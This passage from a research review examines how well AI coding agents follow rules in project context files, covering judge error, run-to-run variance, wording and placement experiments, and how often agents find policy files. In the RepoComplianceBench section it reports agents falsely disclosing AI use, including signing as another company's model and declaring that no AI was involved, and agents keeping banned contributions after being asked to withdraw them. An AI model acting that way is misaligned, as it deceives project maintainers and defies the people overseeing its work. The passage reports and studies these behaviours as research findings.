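Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of the constraints a model meets and 30 percent of those it violates. A model that meets 80 percent of its constraints then scores 78 percent, and one that meets 70 percent scores 72 percent. The judge's errors shrink the gap from 10 points to 6, but the better model still ranks first.

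This works only if the judge treats both models alike. If the weaker model describes its work so persuasively that the judge passes 60 percent of its violations, it scores 81 percent and ranks first. So a judge can be good enough to compare models in general and still score a particular model unfairly.

All-or-nothing scores are much more sensitive to the judge's mistakes than per-constraint scores are. Suppose an agent satisfies all 33 constraints in a task, and the judge correctly passes each one 98 percent of the time. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the agent has only a 51 percent chance (0.98³³) of a perfect score. With a judge that is right 95 percent of the time, the chance is 18 percent. An agent that breaks one constraint can also get a perfect score if the judge misses the violation.

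Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.1 percent on OctoBench, where tasks average about 33 checks. If the judges passed each kept constraint 95 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, even a flawless agent would score only about 18 percent. So either the judges pass kept constraints more often than that, or their mistakes cluster in certain runs. Some runs counted as failures may still contain no real violation. Researchers could reduce this problem by having people recheck the runs with only one or two reported violations.

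### Constraints without a clear answer

Sometimes a verdict is unreliable because the constraint is ambiguous or impossible to verify. Peng and colleagues removed about 6 percent of the requirements in their source benchmarks for these reasons, including one that asked for the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date or source. Even after this filtering, their two groups of labelers disagreed on nearly one verdict in ten, so when a judge disagrees with a person, the judge isn't always wrong.

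Ding and colleagues audited OctoBench's checks and found a few that were ambiguous or combined several requirements, and others that relied on a rule the task never stated. These problems were most common in checks on tool schemas and skill files, which may help explain the low per-constraint rates for skill files.

A small share of faulty checks can affect many all-or-nothing scores. If 4 percent of checks were faulty and spread at random, about 74 percent of tasks with 33 checks would contain at least one. The real share of affected tasks is probably lower, because the faults cluster and a faulty check can still produce the right verdict.

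### Repeated runs and near ties

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same reply. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times with some randomness in its output and measured the share of constraints whose verdict varied. It was 5.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14.7 percent for GPT-5.2, both with reasoning, and 35.4 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the most stable judge at 2.9 percent, was not the most accurate.

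Agents also vary from run to run. In Harness-IF, a model's accuracy on the same task differed by an average of 15.6 points between its best and worst of three runs. This is more than the 13.7 points between the first and last models on the leaderboard, so Huang and colleagues conclude that a single round can't distinguish models ranked next to each other.

That comparison makes the leaderboard look less reliable than it is, because each model's score averages 60 tasks and much of the variation cancels out. If the variation is roughly normal and independent between tasks, a model's score for a whole round would typically be off by about 1 point. Averaging three rounds reduces the error further, but six of the 11 gaps between neighboring models are also smaller than 1 point.

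The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. Huang and colleagues estimated it with a bootstrap. They drew 2,000 new sets of tasks at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, recalculated the scores for each, and took the middle 95 percent of the results as a confidence interval. For every pair of neighboring models on the list, the interval for the difference in accuracy included zero, so the data don't show which of the two is better. Models far apart on the list differ by much more, so the intervals don't show that all 12 are equal. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of judge.

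OctoBench's published margins cover only the differences between judges, so they can make its results look more precise than they are. Kimi K2 Thinking's all-or-nothing rate is 13.0 percent, plus or minus 0.2. But with 217 tasks and three runs of each, a rate near 13 percent has a sampling margin of roughly 3 to 5 points, depending on how similar the three runs are. The models in third to sixth place are within 2 points of each other, so their order could easily change with a different set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's 10-point lead over second place is probably real.

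## What happens in real repositories

A benchmark can rank models reliably but poorly predict how well they follow a real project's rules, because its designers choose the rules, tasks and wording. On OctoBench, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 97.9 percent of the checks on project files in Claude Code. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined commits, or saved sets of changes, that agents had made in public repositories. Claude Code's commits followed the average rule in a project's context file only 52.2 percent of the time. The two studies used different rules, models and checking methods, so the gap has several possible causes.

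### What projects tell their agents

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) searched 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October 2026 for an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top-level folder. At least one of these files appeared in 26.3 percent of the repositories, and in 59.6 percent of the 89 most popular. The median project's instructions had 818 words, and a tenth of projects had more than 3,000.

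Language models split these files into 341,852 statements, or about 57 per project. In the average project, 52.6 percent of the statements were rules, 29.8 percent were descriptions, and the rest were references such as commands and links. At those proportions, a project with 57 statements would have 30 rules, about as many as Huang and colleagues give an agent for each Harness-IF task.

The rules most often concern code conventions (in 74.4 percent of projects), building and delivering the software (72.6 percent), and how the agent should work (67.3 percent). The most common specific rule, found in 49.7 percent of projects, is to verify work before declaring it done. Most instructions (74.0 percent) are commands with no reason given. The topic figures are rough, because Zarzycki's hand labels for 60 statements matched the models' labels for subject area only about half the time.

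### Rules checked against real commits

Voria and colleagues collected 621 versions of context files from 268 repositories, along with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex made while those versions were in effect. A language model extracted the instructions from the files, and the researchers kept only those they could check.

| Requirement added at each stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
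| The model identified it as a candidate instruction | 14,902 |
| The file states it explicitly | 10,324 |
| It asks for a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Following it leaves evidence in the commit | 6,552 |
| It has an accepted checking script | 4,123 |
| It applies to at least one commit | 2,053 |

The fourth stage removes many rules about process, such as "run the linter", because following them leaves no trace in the changed files. The study therefore can't check much of what projects ask for, including most rules about verifying work. Only 18 of the final 2,053 instructions concern security.

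To check the rest, the researchers had a language model write ten scripts and ten tests for each instruction. Each test paired a made-up commit that followed the instruction with one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two tests and another script agreed with it on enough of them. They then ran each accepted script on every commit that touched a relevant type of file, which produced 18,594 verdicts.

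An instruction's compliance rate is the share of relevant commits that follow it. For example, if an instruction requires tabs in Python files and two of the four commits that change such files comply, its rate is 50 percent. The mean rate was 59.8 percent, but few instructions were near it. Agents followed 1,116 instructions (54.4 percent) in every commit checked, 766 (37.3 percent) in none, and only 171 in some but not all.

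### Always or never

Voria and colleagues compare this pattern to a switch rather than a dial. However, there is little evidence for each instruction. The median instruction applied to three commits, and 540 instructions applied to just one. A single commit can only give a rate of 0 or 100 percent.

The small number of commits per instruction can't fully explain why agents followed most instructions either always or never. If agents had a 60 percent chance of following each instruction on each commit, they would have followed only 28 percent of instructions with three commits always or never (0.6³ + 0.4³). With five commits, the share would be 9 percent. In the study, it was 87.3 percent for instructions with at least three commits and 86.2 percent for those with at least five.

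Some of the split may come from the scripts instead of the agents. One of the researchers reviewed 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67, or 71.3 percent, correctly checked the instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If a context file illustrates its naming rule with a class called UserService, a faulty script might demand that exact name and fail nearly every commit. Other scripts are too lenient. In a test, 62.3 percent of the accepted scripts passed a commit with nothing relevant in it. The researchers skipped commits without the right type of file, but a commit with the right type can still contain nothing the rule covers. Either fault would push an instruction's pass rate toward 0 or 100 percent, no matter how many commits the instruction applied to.

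The scripts also read whole files, not just the lines that changed, so an old violation in a file that agents edit often could fail one commit after another. Voria and colleagues describe their rate of non-compliance as a minimum because lenient scripts miss violations, but overly strict scripts inflate it, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't calculate the net effect.

The study also doesn't control for what agents do by default, which could make compliance look higher than it is. Compliance could also look lower than it is, because a commit doesn't show whether the harness loaded the context file or whether the user told the agent to ignore a rule.

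The comparisons between groups have similar problems. Copilot's average was 66.0 percent, compared with 52.2 percent for Claude Code and 51.2 percent for Codex. Copilot still led Claude Code among instructions with more commits, but the agents' context files contain different rules, so Copilot's may have been easier to follow. Rules about testing had a lower average (49.2 percent) than rules about implementation details (63.6 percent), and this difference also remained among instructions with more commits.

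Nearly three in ten scripts were faulty, so the 52.2 percent for Claude Code is weak evidence that OctoBench overstates compliance. The study has better support for its finding that results differ greatly between instructions, which makes a project's average a poor guide to compliance with any particular rule.

### One rule in four wordings

Controlled experiments are less realistic, but they rule out more alternative explanations. Tsuchida and colleagues took 86 programming tasks from 10 repositories that already had context files and added one rule to the end of each file. The rule required the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" below the first line of every Python function it added or modified.

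The researchers worded the rule in four ways and ran each version three times per task. A session counted as compliant only if every function had the comment.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 5 (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) | Qwen3-Coder-Next (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct command | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| The command plus a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| "If you add or modify" a function, add the comment | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
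| "Never add or modify" a function without the comment | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The other three models also did worse with the conditional wording than with the direct command, although the difference for Qwen3-Coder-Next could easily be chance. This fits the low scores for conditional constraints in AgentIF. Giving a reason for the rule (an audit system uses the comment) made no real difference to Opus's results, worsened Sonnet's and improved gpt-oss-120b's. Projects therefore have little cause to add reasons to all their unexplained rules.

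The "never" wording uses a double negative to require the same action as the other wordings. Sonnet's 17.3 percent therefore doesn't show that it would ignore an ordinary ban, such as one on committing passwords.

The two open models stayed under 21 percent with every wording. They ran in a different harness from the Claude models, so the cause could be the models, the harness or the combination. The all-or-nothing scoring of each session also lowers every model's results.

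### Length, position and contradiction

McMillan used almost the same rule but scored each function separately, in 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied four features of the context files.

| Feature | Settings | Functions with the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the main file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
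| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Top, one quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| A contradicting rule in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7, 64.1 |

None of the four had a statistically detectable effect. The evidence against an effect is strongest for length and contradiction, where a Bayesian analysis favored no effect by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. For position and number of files, McMillan rules out effects larger than about 6 percentage points. That seems too confident. The largest measured differences were about 6 points, with a margin of error of about the same size, so a true difference of 10 points would fit the data.

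The result for contradictions is surprising because real projects do contradict themselves. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections, each pair from instruction files in the same repository, and found that 16.1 percent gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, an app for recording location history, AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires a rival program, Biome.

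McMillan's contradiction was less direct than Dawarich's. The second file banned all comments inside functions except documentation but didn't mention the "tracked" comment, so an agent could reasonably treat the specific rule as an exception to the general one. Dawarich's two rules are equally specific, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do with them.

The task mattered more than any feature of the files. Agents included the comment in 71.3 percent of functions when building an analytics page but in 45.1 percent when reorganizing a sidebar, although both tasks involved about 16 functions. On two tasks with only one or two functions, the rate was above 80 percent. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly changed existing code, so it isn't clear whether such work is harder in general or this task was unusual.

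Compliance also tended to fall during a session. The odds that an agent included the comment dropped by an average of 5.6 percent with each additional function, so an agent that started with a 70 percent chance of including it would be down to about 57 percent ten functions later. The drop varied widely by task. The odds fell by about 17 percent per function on the analytics page but showed no clear trend on a task about user logins. McMillan noticed the pattern while analyzing the data and recommends that others try to replicate it.

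Agents often followed the rule again after breaking it. In sessions with at least one omission, the first omission usually came around the fourth function, and agents included the comment in 55.0 percent of later functions.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), a paper about the command-line coding agent OpenDev, describes a similar problem. An agent told to run the tests after every edit does so for a few turns and then stops. OpenDev's harness inserts a short reminder just before the agent is likely to go wrong. In early experiments, reminders worked noticeably better as user messages than as system messages.

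### Rules the agent never opens

In both experiments with the marker comment, the harness put the rule into the prompt automatically. Projects also keep rules in places that a harness may not load, such as contribution guidelines, separate policy files and templates for pull requests (proposed changes to a project). When the harness doesn't load these rules, the agent has to find them itself.

Yang and colleagues tested this with RepoComplianceBench, which has 106 reported problems from 49 repositories with rules about AI contributions. Some projects ban AI contributions. Others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks or leave a particular step to a human. The agent had to fix the problem and prepare a pull request, but it wasn't told to look for any rules.

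The agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 unaided runs, or 3.5 percent (excluding tasks whose rule was in a file that the harness loads automatically). Of the 248 violations in these runs, 242 occurred without the agent opening the file. The other six occurred even though the agent opened it.

In McMillan's sessions, the agent also broke rules it had mentioned. It explicitly mentioned the comment rule in 112 sessions, but 28 percent of the functions in those sessions lacked the comment.

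A simple formula separates the two steps. Let f be the chance that an agent finds a rule, k the chance that it keeps the rule after finding it, and d the chance that it satisfies the rule by default:

Compliance = f × k + (1 − f) × d

When f is only 3.5 percent, compliance depends almost entirely on d. The unaided scores therefore mostly reflect the models' habits, such as how often they run a project's checks anyway.

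### What reminders, quotations and feedback changed

Yang and colleagues then tried three kinds of help. A reminder added one sentence to AGENTS.md, saying that contributions must follow the project's AI policy but not what the policy required. A quotation added the rule itself. Feedback was a single message, sent after a failed run, that named the broken rule and asked the agent to fix its work. The table shows the share of runs that complied, and the last column also counts runs that had complied without feedback.

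| Rule | Model | Unaided (%) | Reminder (%) | Quotation (%) | Feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23 | 14 | 20 | 81 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 17 | 31 | 60 | 55 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 40 | 60 | 76 | 96 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 37 | 77 | 97 |
| Run the required checks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54 | 48 | 46 | 97 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | 8 | 8 | 100 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 92 | 84 | 92 | 100 |
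| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 46 | 42 | 90 |
| Decline banned work | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

Most of these percentages come from 25 to 30 runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

When the rule is quoted, the model doesn't have to search for it, so its score estimates k, how often it keeps a rule it has found. On the disclosure rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 37 percent without the quotation and 77 percent with it. By this estimate, 40 of the 63 points it originally lost came from not finding the rule, and 23 came from not keeping it.

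Finding the rule made no clear difference to whether agents ran the required checks. GPT-5.3-Codex had the rule in its prompt and still ran the checks in only 8 percent of runs. After feedback, it ran them every time, so it was already capable of running them. Yang and colleagues say reminders and quotations also made agents run these checks more often, but in their results only feedback did.

The feedback was unusually helpful because it identified exactly what the agent had done wrong. A real project would need its own way to detect violations before it could give such feedback. Like the repair tests in MultiCodeIF and OctoBench, this test also did not control for the effect of a second attempt.

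Even with feedback, some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as "Claude", a model from a different company. Some agents ticked a box in the pull request template declaring that no AI was involved.

No agent declined banned work without help. GPT-5.5 declined once with a reminder and three times with a quotation, although Yang and colleagues state that no agent declined under any condition. After feedback that named the ban and asked the four agents to withdraw the work, they did so in 13 of 117 runs. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 of its runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex in 28 of 30. That difference could easily be chance, though Yang and colleagues take it as a sign that more capable models resist withdrawal more.

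The scoring of bans is strict, since an agent complies only if it states that it is declining because of the policy. An agent that fixed the bug and warned the user not to submit the fix would fail, although the user might want the fix for a private copy and nothing in the experiment reached the actual projects. Strictness is less of an objection to the feedback runs, in which the agents kept their work after a direct request to withdraw it.

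The rules that reserve a step for a human had similar results. No agent followed them in any unaided run, but there were only 9 or 10 runs per agent. Yang and colleagues recommend that projects enforce such rules and bans outside the agent, for example with an automated check that blocks the contribution.

Sometimes the harness, rather than the model, determines whether an agent finds a rule. According to Zarzycki, Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md only on September 18, 2026. McMillan had to add a line to CLAUDE.md to import AGENTS.md. In the census, 2,566 projects had an AGENTS.md file and no CLAUDE.md, so earlier versions of Claude Code would not have loaded their rules automatically.

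### Whether context files help agents solve tasks

An agent can follow a context file closely without solving more problems. Gloaguen and colleagues compared four agents with and without context files on 138 tasks from 12 repositories, counting a task as solved if the code passed its tests. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, and files written by language models lowered it by 2 percent, though either change could be due to chance.

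Agents given the files used the tools that the files named, ran more tests, searched and read more files, and took about three more steps per task. Many files include an overview of the repository to help agents navigate it, but agents with an overview didn't reach the relevant code any sooner.

Context files may still be useful despite these results, since the tests rarely check a project's conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting them to requirements that an agent couldn't learn from the rest of the repository, such as unusual conventions.

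*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect on correctness in 288 runs on up to 17 tasks. Claude Code solved 53.3 percent of its tasks without a context file and 55.6 percent with one, while Codex went from 58.8 to 56.9 percent. The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Khatri estimated that it had only a 57 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 30 percentage points.

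One possible explanation is Khatri's finding that near misses generally came from coding mistakes rather than from missing information. In one task, an agent built an entire optimization step for a compiler but introduced a bug that no description of the project would have prevented.

Context files may have more effect on how efficiently an agent works, but the evidence is mixed. Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs, while Voria and colleagues cite research by Jai Lal Lulla and others that associates AGENTS.md files with a 28.6 percent shorter running time. Differences in what the files contain could explain some of the disagreement. In Khatri's study, the context file for a compiler called opshin includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and its average time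 fell from about 45 to 34 minutes. This comparison covers only five tasks, and on another project, whose tests are fast, Claude Code was slightly slower with the context file.
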